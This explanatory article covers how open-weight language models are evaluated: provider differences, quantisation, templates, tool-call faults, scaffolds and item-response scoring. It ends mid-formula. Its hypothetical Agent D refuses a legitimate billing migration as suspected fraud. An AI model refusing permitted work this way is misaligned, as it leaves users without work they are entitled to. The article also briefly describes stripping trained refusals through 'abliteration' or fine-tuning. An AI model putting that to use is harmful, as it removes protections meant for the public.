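# Evaluating open-weight language models: capability, endurance on long tasks, and compliance with instructions

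## What open-weight models are and what evaluators want to know about them

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through its developer's services or those of licensed hosts. Meta helped popularise open-weight models with Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew new attention to them with its R1 model in early 2025, as Krywko (2026) recounts in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Evaluators mostly want to know what a model can do, how long it can keep doing it, and whether it follows its users' instructions.

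### What a download gives its user

A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions or trillions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model can predict text. They store much of what the model has learned. People who use GPT or Claude through an app send text to another company's machines and get text back, but they can download the model itself in the case of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was unveiled by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026.

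In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined how researchers use open models. They reviewed about 550 papers, found 258 that needed access to weights, and compared them with 137 papers that used closed models. They sorted the uses into eight kinds. Five are impossible without the weights, including compressing a model, combining it with another model and continuing its general training on new text. Two more, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and examining a model's internals, are possible through some closed services but only in a limited way. The eighth is prompting, or sending text in and studying what comes out, which was almost all that researchers with closed models did.

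Miller and colleagues use "open-source" for an open-weight model that also comes with its code, adequate documentation of its training data and a permissive licence. Many open-weight models lack that documentation, so an outsider cannot look up whether a test's questions were in the training data.

Running a downloaded model also takes suitable hardware. Most of the models in that study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, few enough for one graphics processor or a small cluster. At eight bits per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes, many times the memory of a single chip. So most users of the largest models go to an inference provider, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. Some providers use quantisation, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but may reduce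 its quality. Many providers can sell access to the same open-weight model, and the results can differ from one provider to the next.

### The evaluators and the leading models

Two of the main evaluators are government bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce, and compares American and Chinese models. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart and has tracked the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones. METR, a Californian non-profit, is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Artificial Analysis, a company, compares models and inference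 providers for customers choosing between them.

Developers also test their own models and usually publish the scores at launch, but they have a stake in the outcome. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two closed models from Anthropic. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI had built.

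A developer's benchmark scores can be accurate and still be hard to interpret. Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December with scores on twelve benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks but loses on all three of Amazon's internal ones. Amazon keeps the internal tasks out of training and considers them the most objective measure. There is a case for this, because a held-out benchmark, whose questions are unpublished, protects against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination may explain some of Kimi's lead on the public tests. But Amazon drew the internal tasks from its own businesses, so they may resemble the work it built Ergo for, and outsiders cannot inspect them to find out. The public scores do seem sound,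 since Amazon's run of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, gave 63.3%, close to the 65.7% in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

These two models also led in an outside comparison. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on 3 December using an Artificial Analysis index that puts older and newer models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight leaders have trailed closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Moonshot put its weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in early November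 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

Other strong open-weight models at the end of 2026 include Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. How the models rank depends on the test. GLM-5.3, for example, scores slightly higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark in Amazon's table.

### What people use the results for

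Buyers want to know which model can do their work at a price they can afford, and whose machines it will run on. Customers can rent Ergo through Amazon's cloud, or download it and train it further on their own data (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). For many of them, the top score does not decide the choice. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the prices of two models on tasks that both solved on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A buyer with thousands of routine jobs might reasonably pick DeepSeek even though stronger models exist. That reasoning fails for jobs the cheaper model can barely do, because the buyer pays for many attempts and gets few finished results.

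Researchers often need a model whose internals they can examine, so they want to know whether an open-weight model is good enough to stand in for the closed ones that most people use. They also need the model to remain available and unchanged. Miller and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer retires it. A downloaded open-weight model stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy.

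Governments use the results to judge how soon a capability will spread. The usual measure is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. AISI describes the lag in hacking skill as a "preparation time" because, while only closed models have a dangerous skill, defenders with access to those models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone else gets the same tools. Politicians also use the results as arguments. After CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a NIST announcement that the findings showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted," which is a much broader claim than benchmark scores can establish.

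### Why nobody can undo a release

If a developer discovers that criminals are using its closed model to break into computers, it can close their accounts, add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. Each of these steps depends on control over access, which the developer of an open-weight model gives up on release.

System-level safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a host adds around a model, and anyone who runs a private copy can leave them out. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour trained into the parameters. They are included in the download, but people can remove them with further training or with "abliteration", an edit to the parameters that deletes the tendency to refuse. The developer can publish a safer version later, but the old copies keep working and people can keep sharing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe the same difficulties in *Open technical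 problems in open-weight AI model risk management*, noting that people can modify these models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives the cost as roughly $1,000 per attack. Z.ai can block such requests on its own service, but not when people run the model on their own machines.

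So a test is most useful before release, while the developer can still act on it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that it cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. The two government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3 in time. NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

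Because released weights cannot be recalled, it is also worse to underestimate a model's dangerous skills than to overestimate them. A developer who holds a model back because of an overestimate can still release it later, but once the model is out, users have years to find better prompts, build better tools or train it further. Evaluators therefore have to estimate what a determined user could eventually get the model to do, which is harder than recording what it did in a test. UK AISI acknowledges that its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because its testers did not tune their methods to each one.

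### The parts of a test

A model's score depends on several things besides the model. Most of them are easy to see in AutomationBench-AA, a test that Artificial Analysis runs.

A *task* is a piece of work for the model to do. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks, all office jobs in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The *model* does the work, running on machines that belong to an *inference provider* or to the evaluator. A language model alone only produces text, so it also needs a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools, feeds back results and keeps it working in a loop. A model and its scaffold together make an agent. The scaffold in AutomationBench-AA stops the agent after 50 turns of the loop.

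Many tests also set a *token budget*, the maximum amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a word or part of one. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its short hacking tasks and 100 million for an attack on a whole simulated network.

Finally, the *grader* turns the outcome into a score. It can be a program, a person or another language model. In AutomationBench-AA, a program inspects the simulated apps after the agent finishes. It checks objectives, which the agent had to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that were met at the start and that the agent had to avoid breaking. The task score is the percentage of objectives completed, or zero if the agent broke any guardrail.

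### Four agents that score zero

That last rule makes sense for a business that cannot risk damaging its customer database, but it also means that very different failures can get the same score of zero. Suppose a company wants to move its billing program from one programming language to another, which would take a skilled engineer about 20 hours. The instructions forbid changing the invoice format because other software reads the invoices. Four agents attempt the job, and the grader runs hidden tests at the end and gives each agent one point or none.

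Agent A lacks capability, which is what a model achieves when it tries and the test set-up does not hold it back. It never works out how the old program handles currencies, and it would fail a one-hour exercise on that part alone. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look like Agent A. Elicitation is the work of choosing prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows its full capability.

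Agent B writes good code for three hours, then forgets earlier decisions, rewrites parts it had already finished and submits an incomplete program. Its weakness is endurance, which is how well a model keeps making useful progress as a run gets longer.

Agent C delivers a complete, working program but uses a tidier invoice format that nobody asked for. It falls short on instruction following, which means carrying out a request as specified, including its constraints. Agent D declines the job as suspected fraud because the program handles card numbers. It falls short on willingness, which is how often a model attempts what people ask instead of refusing. Compliance covers both instruction following and willingness, but evaluators measure them separately because a model can attempt every job and still ignore some of its conditions.

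The company should replace A, but it could give B the job in shorter pieces, add an automatic format check for C, and explain the purpose of the work to D. To find out which failure they are seeing, evaluators can change one thing and rerun the test. For example, they can give B a clean copy of the project as it stood at hour three, or grade C's program without the format rule.

Without such reruns, even careful evaluators may be unable to tell why a model failed. One of UK AISI's simulated networks requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it cannot tell from the record of the runs whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

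Refusals are easier to separate from capability, though not perfectly. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, and it measured refusals in separate tests. It left the model-level safeguards on throughout, so occasional refusals may still have lowered some capability scores.

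## Which system is being tested: hosting, settings and scaffolds

An open-weight model can get very different scores on the same test depending on which provider hosts it. Epoch AI tested Z.ai's GLM-4.6 at 15 providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It ran the test four times at each provider and changed nothing else. The model got about 80% right at Together and Fireworks but less than 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which takes the figures from Epoch AI's chart.

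Both low-scoring providers returned empty or cut-off replies, and Mancer also rejected requests for exceeding its rate limit. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times, then marked the question wrong if it still failed. For scores on its own benchmarking hub, it almost always resolves such errors before publishing. The gap therefore overstates how much worse GLM-4.6 reasons at these two providers, but it fairly reflects the results a customer with simple retry code would have got.

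Gaps between providers of the same model can close quickly. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at 11 providers on AIME 2025, 30 competition maths problems for school students. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores of 93.3% at six providers, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. Microsoft traced Azure's score to an old version of vLLM, a popular program for running models. That version ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium instead of high. Microsoft fixed the fault within days, and Azure's median rose to 93.3%. *Token Arena* (2026) still found a spread of 9.5 points on the same problems across 19 services offering the model.

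Providers occasionally serve the wrong model altogether. Parikh (2026, *Forty Questions*) identified models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, 92 of 96 services matched the model they claimed to offer. One of the other four sold Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick. Differences in the reasoning setting were more common than swapped models. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before answering on nearly every call at 11 of its 15 services, on no call at three, and on 38% of calls at one.

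### Between the weights and the answer

Quantisation slightly shifts the probabilities from which the model picks each token. One shift rarely matters, but a long solution contains thousands of tokens, and a bad one early on can spoil the rest. Short tests can miss this damage. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recommends checking providers with AIME 2025 because its problems require long answers.

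A low bit count does not prove that a copy is worse than the original, though. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, its reasoning model of November 2025, in four-bit form, so a provider that serves it at four bits is running the original. Willison gives the model's size as 594 gigabytes, compared with 1.03 terabytes for the earlier Kimi K2. Quantisation is also hard to detect from outside. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public services for the small model Llama 3.1 8B with a 16-bit reference copy, and three of them diverged from it more than the other two. Heavy quantisation could explain that, but so could a harmless difference in how the services format their prompts.

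A language model continues a single string of text, so the host's software uses a chat template to turn a conversation into one. The template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and lists the tools the model can use. The model learned one exact format in training, and if a marker is missing, it may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. *AgentProv* (2026) checks for departures from the official template by comparing the number of input tokens a provider reports with the number that template would produce. Parikh reports that 44% of 75 open-weight services on OpenRouter did not follow the official template, and that some had added hidden instructions. Added instructions don't necessarily lower a score, but they mean the evaluator has tested the model with a prompt they never saw.

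Sampling settings control how the model picks each token. Temperature sets how often it picks something other than the most likely token, and top-p rules out the least likely ones. A high temperature causes more errors in long calculations, while a low one can make a reasoning model get stuck repeating itself. Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings explained a significant portion of the odd scores users reported for K2 Thinking. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning.

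Evaluators do not always use the settings that developers recommend. Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists a temperature of 0.6, although Moonshot AI recommends 1.0 for that model. The lower temperature may have made little difference to the results. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That variation could be due to chance because the test has so few questions.

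The handling of earlier reasoning can matter much more. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers or uses a tool. In a long task, the scaffold sends the conversation back to the model at every turn but may omit this reasoning, so the model has to reconstruct its plan from its past actions. The Chinese developer MiniMax (2025) found that keeping the reasoning raised the score of its open-weight model M2 from 64 to 87 on Tau², which tests customer-service agents, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model fixes real bugs in software projects, the score rose only from 67.2 to 69.4. MiniMax blames the losses on a widely used OpenAI interface that has no way to pass reasoning back. MiniMax has an interest in the comparison because it sells a service that can pass reasoning back.

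Keeping earlier reasoning does not help every model on every task. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested this with Qwen3.8-Flash in conversations without tools, and retaining the reasoning lowered the model's average results on three of four tasks. The paper also notes that DeepSeek V4 Flash keeps its reasoning only when it is using tools. For Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI tells users to send back every reply complete with its reasoning. An evaluator therefore has to look up the right choice for each model.

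The program that runs the model can change the result. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five such programs while holding the weights, prompts, sampling, precision and hardware fixed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, varied by 16.6 points between them. The causes included default settings that a user can correct and small numerical differences from the shortcuts that make these programs fast. Readers often can't check for this, because only about 36% of the papers that ran models locally and released no code named the program they used.

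### Tool calls

To use a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format. A parser in the host's software then has to recognise the request and extract the tool's name and inputs. If the parser fails, the tool never runs, and the agent loses a step or stops.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces a failure of this kind to its causes. A developer ran Kimi K2 in vLLM on a set of 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 valid tool calls on that set, but the vLLM copy made only 218. The developer found three faults:

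- vLLM failed to pass on an instruction to the chat template, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often carried on in plain text and never called a tool.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. The template expected plain text and printed the list's code into the prompt.
- The parser expected each call to carry a label such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the parser crashed and discarded the whole call.

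After Moonshot corrected the template, Kimi K2 attempted 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid. Some of the other 318 called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with a component that blocks any token leading to an unlisted tool, and vLLM had nothing similar at the time. So part of the reliability people associated with Kimi K2 came from software that was not included in the download.

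Changing the provider can also change a model's rank. In November 2025 Andon Labs, an AI testing company, reran K2 Thinking on its *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine business. The company had first used a third-party provider, but switched to Moonshot's service because of a suggestion that this would improve tool calling, according to AIToolly's *Kimi K2 Thinking Achieves Top Performance on Vending-Bench* (2025). According to Diakov's description of the resulting chart in an Aigazine article, the model's net worth stayed close to that of other open-weight models in the first run, but finished above all of them and above the human baseline in the second.

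In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, Moonshot cites the rerun as evidence that its service handles tool calls better. That explanation is plausible, but Andon Labs replaced the whole service at once, so a different template or a different treatment of earlier reasoning could also have contributed.

### Cut-off answers and server errors

A model that reaches its output limit before giving its answer gets no credit. Verma measured this effect on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by changing only the output limit.

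| Output limit (tokens) | Correct answers | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Those runs had reasoning turned off. With reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 8.4% because it used all the tokens before starting its answer. Verma advises raising the limit on a separate sample of questions until almost no replies are cut off and the score levels out.

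Larger models working on harder questions need far higher token limits. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs over 32,000 tokens to do GPQA-Diamond properly, and it dropped several providers from that test because their limits were lower. Other providers accepted a high limit but still cut replies off early. In its benchmark guide for Kimi K2.6, Moonshot recommends a limit of 96,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond.

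The rule used to extract final answers can also lower a model's score. Verma scored the same GSM8K replies with three different extraction rules and got results ranging from 54.6% to 90.4%.

Server errors are a more ordinary problem. Epoch AI ran into rate limits and requests that exceeded its ten-minute timeout. Moonshot AI advises evaluators to send few requests at once, stream long replies so the connection does not drop, and retry after temporary faults. Retrying gives a better measure of the model but hides failures that a buyer would have to handle, so the buyer needs the error rate as well as the score.

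Providers also tend to have more trouble with new models. In Epoch AI's tests, providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators, who want to publish soon after a release, when hosting faults are most common.

### The scaffold

In agent tests, the evaluator's software can affect the score as much as the choice of provider. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Its chart covers three scaffolds, with scores between roughly 55% and 72%.

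The scaffold determines which tools the model has, how it edits files and what instructions it receives. One scaffold might let the model replace a few lines of code, while another makes it write commands in an unfamiliar format. Every rejected edit uses up tokens, and the model may run out before it has fixed the bug. Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, perhaps because stronger models can more easily work around a clumsy tool.

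Fifteen points is larger than many differences between models. On the same benchmark, CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 87.1% and GLM-5.2 at 75.3%, using one scaffold for both. If it had used a different scaffold for each, readers could not have told how much of the 12-point gap was due to the models. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

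### Moonshot's Vendor Verifier

After many complaints about tool calls at other providers, Moonshot AI published a test that compares their services with its own. *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that the test sends 4,000 requests to a provider and records whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's service, and whether its calls fit the declared format for the tool's inputs.

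A request consists of a conversation and a list of available tools. In one sample from EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an independent version of the test, a user chats about a picture while a search tool is available. The model on Moonshot's service did not call the tool, so a provider's copy of the model should not call it either.

An F1 score measures agreement between the provider and the official service. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low. Precision is the share of the provider's tool calls that fell on requests where the official service also called a tool. Recall is the share of the official service's tool calls that fell on requests where the provider also called one.

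For example, the official Kimi K2 service called a tool on 1,274 requests, and the repaired vLLM copy did so on 1,325. Both called a tool on about 1,086 of the same requests. The copy's precision was therefore 1,086 / 1,325, or 82.0%, and its recall was 1,086 / 1,274, or 85.2%. The F1 score is twice the number of matches divided by the sum of the two totals, which gives 2 × 1,086 / (1,325 + 1,274) = 83.6%.

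The model's choices are partly random, so even the official service's results vary between runs. When Moonshot reran its own service, F1 averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80% for this version of the model. K2 Thinking is less consistent, averaging 76%, so its threshold is 73%.

Four results from November 2025 for the September version of Kimi K2 show why the test needs both measures.

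| Service | Tool calls | F1 against Moonshot | Well-formed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

The vLLM copy called tools at the right times, but about a quarter of its calls were unusable. Groq's calls were all well formed, but they often came on the wrong requests. Nebius's F1 score implies that it matched about 485 of the official service's calls and missed more than 60% of them. Providers can also make too many calls. With K2 Thinking, a provider called Chutes made 3,657 tool calls against Moonshot's 1,958. Its F1 of 68.1% implies that it matched nearly all of the official calls and added some 1,700 of its own.

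The F1 score counts a match even if the provider's copy calls the wrong tool. It is also measured against Moonshot's service, so a copy that made better decisions than the official one would lose points. This comparison is reasonable for checking whether a copy is faithful, but a high F1 score does not show that the model is good at using tools.

Moonshot has since added other checks, including the AIME problems, a coding test and two tests with images. A provider has to pass a check on its settings before any of these. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the program sends requests with forbidden values, such as the wrong temperature, and checks whether the provider rejects them. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is practical for a company but a lot to ask of an academic who only wants to run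 one benchmark.

### How CAISI set up GLM-5.2

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers instead of using an outside provider, with weights downloaded from Hugging Face. It chose the 8-bit version over the 16-bit one because Z.ai appeared to serve the 8-bit version to its customers. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for temperature, top-p, output limit, context length, system prompt and the handling of earlier reasoning, and set reasoning effort to the maximum.

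Before relying on this set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026. The check could have exposed a broken template, a low output limit or damage from quantisation. The match is good evidence that the model was answering questions properly, but weaker evidence about agent tasks, because neither benchmark requires tools. Kimi K2's faults in vLLM show how much can go wrong with tool calls, so a similar check on a published agent score would have been useful.

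For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. GLM-5.2 and the four models CAISI compared it with all scored between 95% and 100% on the three mathematics tests in the report, so a drop of even 5% would have put GLM-5.2 last on all three.

For most agent tasks, CAISI used the same simple scaffold with every model and set a budget in weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each token it reads, including repeats, counts as 0.02, and each new token it reads counts as a further 0.23. The small weight on repeats matters because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 500,000 are new, has a weighted total of 200,000 + 200,000 + 115,000 = 515,000, just over the 500,000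 that CAISI allowed on SWE-bench Verified.

An evaluator can host a model only if it has the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and TechInformed reports that the model received only a selective set of evaluations because of its hosting arrangements.

### Best, typical or identical set-ups

An evaluator can look for the best setup for each model, use the one a typical customer would have, or give every model the same one. The right choice depends on what the result is for.

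Tests for dangerous skills should use the set-up in which the model performs best, but finding it takes a lot of work, and there is no clear point at which to stop searching. The search can also inflate scores. If a team tries twenty prompts on the test questions and keeps the best one, some of the improvement will be specific to those questions. Tuning on separate questions avoids this. Comparing models is still difficult, since one may score highest only because the most effort went into tuning its set-up.

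A buyer cares more about the typical set-up, but with so many providers there may not be one. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that evaluations should measure a particular provider's service at a particular time, because services for the same model differ in speed, context length and error handling. Their company helps customers choose between providers, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the results from GLM-4.6 and gpt-oss-120b support it. A buyer should test the service they intend to use, and retest it from time to time.

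Epoch AI thinks a standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but that measuring the best they can do requires leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Even in comparisons, identical settings can be unfair. A limit of 32,000 tokens doesn't affect a model that answers in 5,000, but it can greatly lower the score of one that needs 40,000. Dropping earlier reasoning would put MiniMax-M2 at a disadvantage against a model that never relied on it.

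CAISI's compromise seems the best default for comparing models. CAISI kept the tasks, scaffold and token budget the same across models on most of its agent tests, but used the developer's recommended settings for GLM-5.2. Those settings reflect how the developer meant the model to be run, and using them means the evaluator doesn't have to keep searching for improvements.

UK AISI gives no measurement to support its view that its untuned set-up underestimates open-weight models only slightly. It also ran the open-weight models through services other than their developers' own, where faults in templates or tool calls are a particular risk. If such faults lowered the scores, part of the lag AISI measured came from the hosting, and a user with a better set-up could get closer to the closed models' performance than AISI did.

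## Capability: from task scores to a single number

Even with a sound set-up, one benchmark is often poor evidence of which model is more capable. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and four other models show how much the comparison depends on the choice of test. Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) and GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) are closed models. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
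|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

SMT 2025 has 58 competition problems for school students, and the five models' scores on it span 3.7 points, or about two problems. A reader who saw only the mathematics rows could reasonably conclude that the models are equally good. Mythos Preview has the lowest score on SMT 2025 but the highest on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Its PortBench score is almost twice GLM-5.2's.

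A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. Evaluators can switch to a harder test, but older models may all score near zero on it, so evaluators lose the comparison with them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

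Models' scores can also cluster well below the maximum. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning on which models score between 60% and 90%. The top 15 models are as little as three points apart.

Each benchmark also covers a narrow skill. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench Verified and trails it by 17 on PortBench, though both are software tests. This leaves a lot of room for selective reporting. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviews results on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published for Kimi K3. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A report that included only those 12 could truthfully show K3 beating Fable 5 on every benchmark.

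### Item response theory

Evaluators therefore combine many tests. Several evaluators use item response theory, a method for comparing students who answered different exam questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ (theta) and each task has a difficulty δ (delta). The theory relates θ and δ to p, the probability that the model solves the task.

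Probabilities are awkward to work with because they cannot go below 0 or above 1. Odds are easier. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, and the theory assumes that it equals ability minus difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))) = σ(θ − δ)

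where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. This is the one-parameter version of the theory, because tasks differ only in difficulty.

Suppose models A and B attempt the same task. Their log-odds differ by (θ_A − δ) − (θ_B − δ), which equals θ_A − θ_B. The difficulty cancels out, so A's odds are the same multiple of B's odds on every task, and one number per model is enough to compare them. The constant ratio is a strong assumption, because it rules out A being better than B at coding but worse at chemistry.

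CAISI rescales θ so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings. A tenfold increase in the odds corresponds to an increase of ln 10 ≈ 2.303 in θ, so one unit of θ equals 400 / 2.303 ≈ 174 points. In general, a lead of d points multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400).

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead, so its odds on the same task are 10^(199/400) ≈ 3.14 and its chance of success is 3.14 / 4.14, or about 76%. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gives odds of about 14.1 and a chance of about 93%. The same calculation works for harder and easier tasks.

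| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 95% | 98.4% | 99.6% |

The last row shows why saturated tests are uninformative. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the middle task but less than five on the easy one, where a few unlucky mistakes could hide the gap.

These percentages apply to single tasks, so GPT-5.5 won't necessarily score 93% on a benchmark where DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 50%. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the tasks 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, which averages to 50%. GPT-5.5 would average only 71%, because it can improve very little on the easy half and would still fail most of the hard half.

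CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the table of results. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Once CAISI has estimated the difficulties, it does not need to run a model on every task. For example, it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, and used the estimated ability and difficulties to estimate a score of 32% on the full set.

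Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Small differences may be noise. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, with a 95% confidence interval of ±28 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, a score of 749, with an interval of ±46. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the 51-point difference is about 54 points, so the ranking of these two models could be due to chance.

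### The Epoch Capabilities Index

CAISI's method uses results on individual tasks, but many benchmarks publish only a model's average. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with these averages instead, which lets it draw on far more tests. Its formula adds a slope α to each benchmark:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

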